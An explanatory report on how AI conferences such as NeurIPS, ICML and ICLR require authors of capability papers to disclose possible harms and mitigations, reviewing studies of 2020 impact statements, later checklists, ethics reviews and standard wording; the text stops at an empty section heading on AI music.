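# What AI capability papers disclose about preventing harm, and whether disclosure requirements worked

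## What are papers asked to disclose about harm, and what would count as success?

Disclosure requirements in artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that require the people who build a system to state in writing what harm it could do and what they did to prevent it. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, required every submitted paper to include a passage on its possible effects on society. Other conferences wrote their own versions. AI companies pledged to publish safety information about their most capable models, and lawmakers in some US states and the European Union have since made parts of those pledges mandatory.

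A capability paper is a paper or technical report whose main contribution is making an AI system able to do more. A paper that makes a language model better at writing software, or a robot arm quicker, can be complete and correct without mentioning who might get hurt, while a paper on detecting hate speech can hardly avoid discussing harm. Disclosure rules push authors of capability papers to say who might get hurt and to describe mitigations, which are steps that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as filtering the training data, restricting who can use a model, or stopping a robot on contact.

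### Three settings

In machine learning, conferences fill most of the role that journals fill in other sciences. Besides NeurIPS, the main ones are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The organizers ask for the disclosure, and other researchers read it as anonymous reviewers. At two of the three conferences, omitting it can get a paper rejected before anyone looks at the results. The two main formats are the impact statement, a passage in the paper on its possible effects on society, and the paper checklist, a fixed list of questions that authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification for each answer.

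Companies usually announce their strongest models outside peer review, in a model report (also called a system card or model card) that covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They face pressure to write one from public pledges, from law in some places, and from their own safety frameworks, which are published rules for which dangerous abilities a company tests for and which safeguards each result requires. Customers, journalists, outside researchers and officials read the report, but none of them can hold back a release the way reviewers can hold back a paper. Where no law applies, a company that leaves something out risks little beyond bad press. Much of the evidence comes from first-party evaluation, which is testing by the system's developer. Third-party evaluation, which is testing by someone outside the company, often depends on the access the developer grants.

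Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as robots and automated vehicles. Much current work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Some of these papers go to general conferences such as ICML, which lists robotics among its topics and requires the same impact statement for a robot paper as for one on language models. Others go to specialist meetings such as the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). Safety regulators also oversee vehicles on public roads, and can order companies to report crashes and penalize those that do not. Conference reviewers, unlike regulators reading a crash report, learn only what the authors chose to say about a machine in their laboratory.

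### How a paper moves through review

Authors upload an anonymized paper by a fixed deadline. The organizers reject submissions that break the formal rules (desk rejection) and send each remaining paper to several reviewers, many of whom have papers in the same round. The reviewers write comments and give scores. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may change their scores. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then recommends a decision to the program chairs, who run the selection.

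What authors can do during the rebuttal varies by conference. ICLR lets them upload a revised paper while the discussion is open. NeurIPS allows only written replies, so an author who agrees to add a safeguard can only promise it for the final version. CoRL gives authors a one-page rebuttal and doesn't let them update the paper until after acceptance, according to *New this year*, its notice about the 2026 meeting.

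A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can raise an ethics flag, which refers the submission for ethics review. The NeurIPS review form has boxes for eight kinds of major concern, including "safety and security". Flagged papers go to volunteer ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers, mainly during two weeks in July. Ethics reviewers comment on the papers, and at NeurIPS the authors may reply. At both NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but the program chairs may do so in extreme cases.

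The three conferences ask for rather different things.

| Conference | What authors supply | If it is missing | Cost in pages | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Paper checklist; no separate impact section needed | Desk rejection | None for the checklist; discussion of harm in the main text counts toward nine pages | Reviews of accepted papers; rejected papers only if the authors agree |
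| ICML 2026 | Impact statement; stock wording allowed | Rejection without review | None | Accepted papers with their original submissions and reviews; rejected ones only if the authors agree |
| ICLR 2027 | Acknowledgement of the code of ethics; ethics statement optional | No penalty for omitting the statement | None, up to one page | All submissions and reviews, including rejected and withdrawn papers |

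NeurIPS desk-rejects a paper that lacks the checklist, but it tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors who are open about possible harm. This is sensible, because punishing candor would teach authors to keep quiet. Still, an author who answers every question thinly faces little risk unless a reviewer objects. A reviewer who does object has some grounds to act, because NeurIPS reserves its two highest overall scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and it treats failure to discuss dual use (harmful uses of a method built for good ones) as a possible reason to demand a revision or reject.

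Reviewers' attention is also scarce. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of a little over four per reviewer. The chairs accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew another 5,042. Authors could submit the more than 13,000 rejected or withdrawn papers to another conference, with or without changes. The next reviewers may not know about the earlier objections. NeurIPS, for example, tells its reviewers not to search for a paper's previous reviews, because they might reveal who wrote the paper.

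Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, describe this as a problem of leverage. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Reviewers can influence the work only after that, and they lose that influence if they reject the paper.

### The original proposal

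The proposal to use peer review this way predates the NeurIPS rule. In *It's Time to Do Something*, an essay first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the negative effects, and compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative. In many fields, a reviewer could start doing this immediately, without a committee, and cite the essay as justification. For work that never goes through peer review, they hoped technology journalists would ask the same questions.

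"Reasonable" has to carry a lot of weight in that rule, and the group offered a simple first threshold: if the press has given a relevant harm significant coverage, the authors should address it. They should also support what they write with citations. One of the worked examples is a proposal for robots that care for older people at home. Reviewers would turn it down unless it dealt with the jobs that such robots could eliminate. (The example does not raise the chance that a robot might injure the person in its care.)

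Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject research for being harmful. They proposed that researchers whose paper has a net negative effect should first describe technology or policy that could offset it. If even that fails, the conference should publish the paper anyway, and the researcher's choice of projects should count in hiring, tenure and promotion. Conferences would thus penalize papers for not discussing harm, and largely leave it to employers to penalize the harm itself. Some organizers in computer security want conferences to go further. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of security and privacy conferences, a former program chair argues that people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to stop if conferences never reject anyone for it.

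One objection is that nobody can predict how others will use a technique. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already make such uncertain predictions whenever they promise benefits, but leave the harms unexamined. Their reply is hard to rebut for applied work, but weaker for a theorem about optimization, because its authors may promise no social benefit.

They also expected some authors to resort to boilerplate, text general enough to fit almost any paper. They discouraged it, but thought even boilerplate would be better than the existing practice, in which papers almost never considered negative effects.

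### What could go right or wrong

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) were less sure. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, they compared the new NeurIPS rule with older ones. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects, review research before it starts but look mainly at its direct effects on participants. Funding bodies also review research early and consider its broader effects, but their forms mostly invite applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked researchers to describe broader effects, both good and bad, after they had already finished the work.

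They saw four possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods and could anticipate uses and failures sooner than a regulator would. That warning would let somebody act, whether by changing the research, building a countermeasure or writing a policy. Regularly reflecting on harm might, over years, change what researchers choose to work on. And many statements together could help the field coordinate by showing where researchers agree and disagree about a risk.

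The list of dangers is longer. Statements might be vague, biased or speculative. Authors might treat ethics as a final formality or come to resent it, and readers might feel safer than they should. Prunkl and colleagues also worried that asking computer scientists to settle a method's social consequences in a paragraph would trivialize the question by suggesting that a paragraph is enough. An ethicist would not be asked for a similar statement on whether a concept of fairness is computationally feasible.

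Several of these predictions rest on ordinary incentives. Near a deadline, writing the impact statement takes time from the experiments, which decide acceptance. Authors at companies may have employers who prefer to publish only minor risks. Prunkl and colleagues' best evidence came from nanoscience, where Owen and Goldberg had studied grant applicants required to submit a register of risks. Most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth." Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

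Reviewers may also lack the expertise to assess harm. Review boards reach widely different verdicts even on the narrower question of harm to participants. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM debated at length a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge, and eventually published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Training and guidance might help, but Prunkl and colleagues warned that overly prescriptive guidance could itself produce boilerplate, while too little leaves authors unsure what to write.

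Hecht and colleagues consider boilerplate better than saying nothing, but on Prunkl and colleagues' account it could do harm if it reassures people or teaches them that writing these statements is an empty exercise. The disagreement is at least partly empirical. If stock phrases are a stage that a field passes through, statements should get more specific with practice.

### Four tests of success

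"Did it work?" can mean several things here, and a requirement can do well on one of them and badly on another.

- Presence: the disclosure is there, in the required place.
- Specificity: it names a particular harm and a particular mitigation.
- Effect: the requirement, or a reviewer acting on it, changed the research or its release. The authors dropped a dataset, say, or added a safety test, or restricted access to the model.
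- Checkability: a reader with the stated materials could find the statement false.

Meeting one of these standards does not imply meeting the others. "We removed dangerous chemistry from the training data" is specific, but nobody can check it without access to the data or a description of the filter. "We release the full model with no restrictions" is easy to check but may not reflect any second thoughts. Authors can also change a project because of a reviewer's objection and never mention it in print.

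Effect is the hardest to establish because a finished paper rarely contains the reason for a decision. Researchers have to compare versions from before and after an objection, or ask the authors. Nishi and colleagues note that, of the three conferences, only ICLR releases all its submissions and reviews. This limits where researchers can make that comparison at scale.

Suppose a team submits a paper to ICML on a robot arm that follows spoken instructions in a kitchen. For the impact statement, the team copies the two sentences that ICML provides for papers whose implications are already well established. In them, the team states that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." The paper meets the rule because it includes a statement, but the statement names no harm and no mitigation.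 The team could add it without changing the robot, the data or the release plan, and no experiment could show it to be wrong because it covers only what the team feels.

Suppose instead that the team had written that the arm stops when it meets more than a stated force, that it did so in 194 of 200 trials against a padded dummy, and that the logs are in the supplement. A reviewer could check that count in the logs, but couldn't tell from the paper alone whether the team ran the trials because ICML asks for a statement or would have run them anyway.

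## What did authors write when NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020?

Before the requirement, influential machine learning papers almost never mentioned possible harms. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They found that 98 papers did not refer to any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. The 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, all of which have harmful uses that other researchers had already studied.

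Birhane and colleagues found that social benefits were fairly scarce too, with 68 of the 100 papers mentioning no societal need. Most authors justified their work to other researchers, for example by pointing to a gap in the theory or the need for a faster method. Hecht and colleagues' complaint that papers advertise benefits and leave out harms therefore fits about a third of these papers. The rest discussed neither benefits nor harms to society, so for papers like these the 2020 rule asked for a new discussion of both.

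This baseline is imperfect because highly cited papers are not typical, and the count would have missed warnings in an appendix or methods section. But many papers would need to contain such warnings to substantially change the figure of 98 in 100.

### The wording and the guidance

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to describe the "potential broader impact" of their work, including ethical questions and future effects on society, both good and bad. The statement had to appear in the submitted and final versions but did not count toward the eight-page limit. VentureBeat reported the rule in late February in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), and full papers were due on June 5, so authors had a little over three months' notice.

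Official guidance was limited. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2020) suggested discussing four things: who might benefit from the research, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data. The first three call for predictions, which reviewers can find implausible but can't check. Only the fourth concerns something that already exists when authors submit. None of the four is about mitigation, so an author could follow the whole template without saying what the team had done to prevent the harms the statement described.

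In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) also told authors that they could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." The exemption for theory is easy to defend, but the one for general work is stranger. A general-purpose learning method may have no particular application precisely because people could apply it to almost anything, and such methods are a large part of what capability papers offer.

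For everyone else, NeurIPS provided a few unfinished sentences about positive impact, negative consequences and failure that authors could complete. It also linked to a white paper and a blog post by Hecht and others, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one paper with an example of a discussion of impact.

Reviewers answered two separate questions under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). The first was whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, and reviewers could answer "yes," "no" or "only partially." The guidelines repeated the requirement there but did not define "adequately." The second was whether the submission raised ethical concerns, such as unfair bias or a primary purpose of harm or injury. Reviewers kept that answer out of their overall score. If the area chair shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would look at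 the paper. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), written for the area chairs who weighed the reviews and recommended decisions, do not mention the impact statement.

In 2020, NeurIPS assured authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but it reserved the right to reject one on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. This nearly reversed the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, under which reviewers would have penalized papers for failing to discuss harm but not for the harm itself.

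### What the statements contained

Every paper in the proceedings had to include a statement, so researchers could study all of them. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the text from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand, finding 185 (about 10% of all papers) in which the authors had in effect opted out.

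Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous, for instance because the authors implied that the section did not apply and then mentioned a real-world application. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Had they counted none or all of them, the total number of opt-outs would have been 140 or 214, still roughly one paper in ten. The 60-word threshold might affect the count more, since an 80-word explanation that a theorem has no social consequences would count as a statement.

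Opting out depended heavily on the subject, as the figures from Ashurst and colleagues show:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Most authors kept their statements short, with a median length of 138 words, and the shortest said only "Not applicable." The longest, at 4,337 words, was in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the company OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and is a clear example of a capability paper. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the team included people whose main contribution was that analysis. The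 long discussion of harm did not prevent the paper from winning one of the conference's best paper awards.

Even without that outlier, statements on language processing averaged 223 words, compared with 166 for computer vision. This is a little surprising, because many of the well-known harmful uses that Birhane and colleagues found missing from earlier papers involve images of people.

Ashurst and colleagues found little sign that company researchers wrote less than academics, even though their employers have reasons to play down risks. Authors opted out in 7% of papers written entirely in industry, 11% of those written entirely in universities and 9% of mixed ones. The industry figure comes from only eight opt-outs. Opt-out rates can't show whether company authors chose to write about minor risks, as Prunkl and colleagues had worried they would. Testing that would require knowing which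 risks the authors had left out.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much the statements discussed good and bad news. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative," and about twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. They call this a crude proxy. The count can miss benefits and harms described in other words, such as help for hospitals or use in surveillance, so the gap between 4.6 and 3.6 is weak evidence of how far authors favored good news.

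In the same count, 80% of statements contained at least one word for "negative." Birhane and colleagues found any mention of harm in 2% of influential papers from before the mandate. The two numbers come from different kinds of papers and different methods, and using a word is a much lower bar than discussing a harm. Still, the difference is too big for copied phrasing or method to fully explain, so the rule did get many people to raise the subject in print.

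### Which harms, and how precisely

Nanayakkara and colleagues did a thematic analysis of the statements, reading them closely, labeling what they discussed, and grouping the labels into themes. They stopped after 300 statements, when further reading turned up no new themes. According to Ashurst and colleagues, who summarize the work, 24% of the sample dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy, 10% with the environment, 10% with interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs) and 6% with labor.

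The low figure for labor stands out because job losses were one of the harms that Hecht and colleagues had used to explain their proposal. The press had covered automation widely enough to meet their threshold, yet only about 18 of the 300 statements touched on it. (Many of the other papers may have had no plausible effect on jobs.)

Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at how authors expressed consequences, including how specific and how certain they were. "Our model may be biased" would fit thousands of papers, so it raises the topic of bias without disclosing anything about a particular model. A disclosure specific to one paper would name the group for which the model makes more errors and give the error rate. The percentages above count both kinds of statement. Some authors in the sample left out negative effects, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed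 effects on their technical field but not on society.

For mitigation, Nanayakkara and colleagues collected authors' recommendations. A recommendation can be sensible and specific, but it usually leaves the work to somebody else. For example, a paper on a diagnostic model might recommend that hospitals test it for bias before using it. That identifies patients as the people affected and hospitals as the ones who should act, but it doesn't report any step the team took itself. Readers would have to look elsewhere in the paper to learn what the team did about the harm, if it did anything.

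Authors also interpreted the requirement differently. Ashurst and colleagues found that some covered only benefits, some considered only whether their work created new harms, some discussed only immediate effects, and some wrote about reproducibility. They suspect that a few authors confused the statements with the impact sections of grant applications, which are mostly for describing benefits. Prunkl and colleagues had warned of similar confusion. The organizers never said precisely whether the statements were meant to raise awareness, predict effects, identify unethical research or make researchers take responsibility, and a good statement for one of these purposes could be a poor one for another.

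Robots were among the most frequently mentioned applications, behind medicine, and the word "safety" appeared 202 times across all the statements. These counts don't establish that roboticists described how they prevented injuries, because "safety" in machine learning can refer to almost any kind of undesirable behavior, from a robot arm hitting someone to a chatbot being rude.

### How authors went about it

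Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about writing the statements. They distributed an anonymous questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media, and had 50 responses at the time of analysis. About 37 respondents had submitted to NeurIPS, which received more than 9,000 submissions that year. Of those respondents, 83.8% (about 31 people) had written the statement with their co-authors and without outside help.

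People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. With 37 submitters, one person's answer changes a percentage by almost three points. The survey therefore shows some of the reactions people had, but gives only a rough idea of how common each was.

Survey responses suggest that most authors put little effort into their impact statements. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Almost half said writing it was not challenging. Others found it difficult because they felt unqualified, or because their work was so far from any application that they felt they were speculating. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers."

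Some respondents found the requirement useful, more for the thinking it prompted than for the statement itself. One said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research." A majority of respondents (56% to 44%) did not think "broader impact" was the right way to frame the task. Abuhamad and Rheault describe a general feeling that assessing impact matters, and uncertainty about who should do it.

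More than 75% of the submitters surveyed by Abuhamad and Rheault believed that reviewers had not considered their statements, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 43.2% were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement. They may have concluded that the standard was low. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statements also had their papers accepted, though Abuhamad and Rheault caution that their sample may be too small to draw conclusions about acceptance.

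### Text and conduct

This evidence covers what authors wrote and how they felt about writing it, but the published statements can rarely show whether the requirement changed anyone's research. For example, a team might drop a dataset because of the requirement and never mention it. Its statement would look worse than a thoughtful one from a team that had finished its system before considering the impact.

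Ashurst and colleagues also studied only accepted papers, roughly a fifth of submissions, which excluded papers that reviewers rejected and projects that researchers abandoned over ethical concerns. Abuhamad and Rheault came closer to studying what researchers did by asking about drafting the statement and its influence on reviews, but their results do not include changes to the research itself.

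Ashurst and colleagues reported evidence of two of the benefits that Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for: reflection among authors and a clearer picture of which problems the field already recognizes. They reported no evidence that authors had anticipated harms earlier or that anybody had acted on a warning. Either would have been hard to find in one year's statements. A policy or countermeasure based on an impact statement might take years to appear, and its creators might not credit the statement.

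There is some evidence that conduct changed in 2020, but it comes from the ethics review that ran alongside the impact statements. Prunkl and colleagues report that the program chairs sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged for ethical concerns. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. The published total of seven doesn't separate dataset removals, which change the research, from impact section revisions, which may change only the text. Telling them apart would require comparing versions of the same paper, as later work on resubmissions does.

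This amounts to at most 11 decisions at a conference with thousands of submissions. It does show that objections could have consequences when someone with the power to reject a paper took them up. Nobody has shown the same for the thousands of impact statements that drew no such objection.

### Was the first year a fair test?

In defence of the 2020 statements, nobody had written one before. Authors had short notice, no training and few examples to follow, and the field had not agreed on what a good statement looks like. Ashurst and colleagues therefore say that one year cannot show the requirement's full potential. Good practice, guidance and effective incentives all take time to develop.

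When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents said examples. Authors did seem to use the guidance they had. Some addressed the template's four points one by one, and the average statement was about as long as the 191-word example NeurIPS had linked to. If authors follow prompts that closely, a fifth prompt asking what they had done to prevent harm might have produced many descriptions of mitigations. NeurIPS could have tried this in a second year with little effort.

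However, examples might not have helped in the way respondents hoped. One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma with time," because authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration." Examples make it easier to write a good statement, but also easier to copy a passable one. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) identified a different obstacle: researchers may fail to foresee a harm because they cannot imagine it. Reading other people's statements could help authors imagine more harms, or it could give them a list of familiar ones to repeat, such as bias and privacy, two of the most common themes in 2020.

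The GPT-3 paper is also a problem for the defence, because its authors had the same notice and official guidance as everyone else. They also had people assigned to the work. The nanoscience applicants who engaged most with wider effects had also brought in specialists from other disciplines. Neither case proves much alone, but together they suggest that expertise and time were scarcer than examples, and another year of the same rule would not have given a small university group more of either.

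The inexperience defence is weakest on incentives, because it does not explain why a one-line statement was enough for some papers, or why a poor one could not by itself lead to rejection. Those were choices that would have affected experienced authors in the same way. Older schemes give some reason to doubt that practice alone would have improved the statements. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications partly on their broader impacts, and Prunkl and colleagues cite complaints from 2007 that many of the resulting statements were poor. The UK's main research funder eventually abolished its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. The comparison is loose, since these schemes mostly concern benefits.

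The 2020 statements were a first attempt, and they are a better test of what authors write when a thin answer has almost no consequences than of what authors could write with training and expert help. The result was a short paragraph, usually about a recognized problem, and most authors doubted that reviewers would take it into account. Whether the writing would have improved in a second and third year is unknown, because NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) still answers a version of the checklist's question about societal impacts.

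## What happened when checklists and standard sentences replaced free text?

When NeurIPS replaced impact statements with a checklist in 2021, it still encouraged authors to discuss negative effects on society, and it published ethics guidelines with examples of possible harms. But harm was now one topic among several, because the organizers also wanted the checklist to encourage good practice in reproducibility, transparency and research ethics (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*).

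The change also addressed two complaints from 2020, whether or not the organizers meant it to. With a fixed list of questions, authors know what to cover, and those who dislike speculating can give a one-line answer.

### The checklist in 2026

The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Most are about the science, such as whether the proofs are complete and whether others could repeat the experiments. The 2026 paper template tells authors to answer "yes," "no" or "N/A" and to justify every answer in one or two sentences. N/A can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. Reviewers and ethics reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper.

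Three of the questions concern harm:

| Topic | What NeurIPS asks | What N/A means |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Does the research conform to the conference's code "in every respect"? | The authors have not read the code |
| Broader impacts | Does the paper discuss both good and bad effects on society? | The work has no effect on society |
| Safeguards | Does the paper describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse? | The paper poses no such risk |

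Answering "no" or "N/A" on the NeurIPS checklist is generally not grounds for rejection. But NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to whether the paper's claims match its results or whether others can reproduce its experiments. It gives no such warning for the three questions about harm, so authors short of time have more reason to work on claims and reproducibility.

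For broader impacts, NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. It excuses foundational research that has no direct path to a harmful use. For example, authors who improve image generators should mention deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of people), but those with a generic method for training neural networks need not, even if it would help people make deepfakes faster. This exemption spares readers hundreds of identical warnings, but it also excuses a lot of capability research, much as the 2020 exemption for general methods did.

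The safeguards question partly fills the gap that the 2020 template left on mitigation, but it covers only the release of data and models that people might misuse. A team that releases nothing can truthfully answer N/A, even if its robot arm could hit somebody in a test kitchen. The NeurIPS code of ethics does cover injuries, including those a technology causes through side effects, but the team can answer for the whole code with a single "yes" on the checklist.

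### Four answers

The following answers come from papers dated 2025 and 2026. They illustrate a range of answers but aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each kind is.

*Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) answers "yes" on safeguards, with the justification "our code will be released with Licences." A license can forbid harmful uses, and NeurIPS recommends licenses that state what a model is for. But the answer does not name the license, so a reader can't tell whether it restricts anything.

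*ARA* (2026) presents an AI system for assessing whether scientific papers are reproducible. Its checklist answer on safeguards is N/A, because "our method and released dataset do not have a risk of misuse." N/A may well be correct, since NeurIPS asks only about high risks, but the justification rules out any risk, which is more than N/A requires, and gives no reason. One fairly obvious misuse is that a busy reviewer could copy the system's verdict without reading the paper.

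Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, propose a better way to run statistical tests while data are still arriving. They answer "no" to the NeurIPS checklist question on broader impacts. They mention one benefit, less p-hacking (rerunning an analysis until the result looks significant), but write that they "did not address any negative societal impacts." The answer is candid and readers can check it against the paper, but it does not explain why they left out harms, and NeurIPS asks authors for that explanation.

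The most informative of the four, also under N/A, is in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The authors report releasing no model weights, scraped datasets or high-risk generators. They also exclude the tested models' raw responses from the public package until they have reviewed the redistribution terms, and they name the file that contains this policy. A reader could check whether the package contains the raw responses, but the authors are withholding them because of licensing, not danger.

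Anyone who simply counted the "yes" answers on safeguards would put the emptiest of these first.

### What remained of the free text

Liu and colleagues used software to search papers accepted in the first year of the new system for phrases such as "societal impact." They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. A year earlier, when a section on it was mandatory, about 90% of accepted papers contained a real attempt at one.

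The software could have missed discussions of impact that used other words. To check, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match, and found no discussion of impact in any of them. Even if one in ten of those papers did discuss impact, a sample that small would include none of them more than a quarter of the time. But an error of that size would only raise the 33% to about 40%, so most of the drop is real. Some of what disappeared was presumably boilerplate.

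Even when authors wrote statements voluntarily, few proposed ways to reduce the harms they identified. Liu and colleagues closely read a random sample of 231 of these statements and found that only 26 (11%) proposed a mitigation, although the NeurIPS guidelines asked authors to discuss mitigation. In another five (2.2%), the authors had put one into practice. One of those five teams responded to concerns about the environmental impact of training large models with an approximation that needs much less computing power. This sounds like part of the paper's technical contribution, so the team might well have built it without any guidelines.

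Some proposals were more usable than others. One team, which hoped to work with hospitals, listed specific settings that would make it harder to attack patients' privacy. Another team worried that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It wrote that someone should ensure the method had no harmful uses, but did not say who should do this or how.

Liu and colleagues describe three groups to whom authors passed responsibility, without counting how often each came up:

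- Practitioners, meaning the people who would apply the method. Authors told them to take "caution" or "care" and gave little further guidance.
- The subfield. Authors argued that their paper had the same problems as every other paper on the topic and added no new ones. One team wrote this about clustering, a family of methods for sorting data into groups.
- Future researchers, who would study the harm or find a way to reduce it.

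This is partly fair, since the inventor of a clustering method can't supervise everyone who uses it, and a hospital does know more about its patients. But every team in a subfield can attribute the field's potential harms to the other teams' work. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) give roughly this kind of answer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, a study of language models that run the same layers repeatedly. They answer "yes" on broader impacts, call the effects of their own work "negligible," and refer readers to an appendix for the clear potential harms of the field. Their claim is easier to accept than the clustering team's because they analyzed existing models and released no new ones.

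Authors in 2021 also tended to attribute harm to causes outside their own work. In 33 statements (14%) they described malicious users, and in 41 (18%) they warned against using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong task. Others blamed biased data or a flawed model that somebody might build on. They mainly named the same few misuses, which were deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, although one team mentioned biochemical weapons. Despite the instruction to concentrate on negative effects, 84 statements (36%) discussed positive effects, usually alongside negative ones.

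Liu and colleagues worry that this kind of writing could backfire, because authors who explain in print that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. The study can't test this because it didn't measure what authors believed before they wrote.

### What the ethics reviewers wanted

The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, which were all the reviews NeurIPS had made public for 2021. The reviews of another 215 papers stayed private because NeurIPS rejected the papers and their authors did not opt to publish the reviews. The study therefore covers less than a fifth of the papers that went through ethics review, and probably leaves out many of the worst cases.

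In 67 of the 96 reviews, reviewers raised matters of judgment such as racial bias, privacy or a dubious dataset. In 21, they raised matters of policy, such as authors not documenting approval for research on people or animals. Reviewers recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews and that they take steps to mitigate it in 26. They suggested adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in six. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" the concerns, only to say how these affected the value of the model.

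The authors had a thin record on mitigation, but the specialists NeurIPS recruited to examine ethics also asked mostly for more text. Even some of the mitigation they requested was further discussion of possible protections.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to drop 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had retracted, and said it had used the dataset because an earlier ICLR paper had. Other authors defended their work by listing its benefits (15 replies) or narrowing the situations in which they expected people to use it (12). NeurIPS checked promised changes before acceptance only in the rare cases where it had made acceptance conditional.

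### ICML's standard sentence

By early 2024, ICML had introduced a mandatory impact statement and standard wording for it, and the 2026 instructions keep both. ICML encourages authors who might copy the wording to consider whether they have something more specific to discuss, and notes that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later refers the paper for ethics review.

ICML lets authors copy its standard sentence instead of discussing a paper's implications if those implications are "well established." This is odd compared with the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, which required authors to discuss a harm if the press had covered it. ICML presumably means the general consequences of progress in machine learning, not a known danger of a particular system, but authors decide for themselves which kind applies to their paper.

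Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the standard wording. Counting them should be easy, at least for accepted papers, because a text search would find every verbatim copy. Standard wording also lets readers recognize an opt-out immediately, an advantage over the 2020 statements, in which Ashurst and colleagues had to identify opt-outs by hand.

ICML has also asked for specific content. In its 2025 ethics rules, it told authors whose datasets contained copyrighted material to acknowledge this and address it in the impact statement. Authors already know whether they used such data, so they do not have to predict anything.

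Other conferences leave more to authors. ICLR and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, both make the ethics section optional. ACL Rolling Review does expect a limitations section, and neither section counts toward its page limit.

### Optional and mandatory statements in AI music

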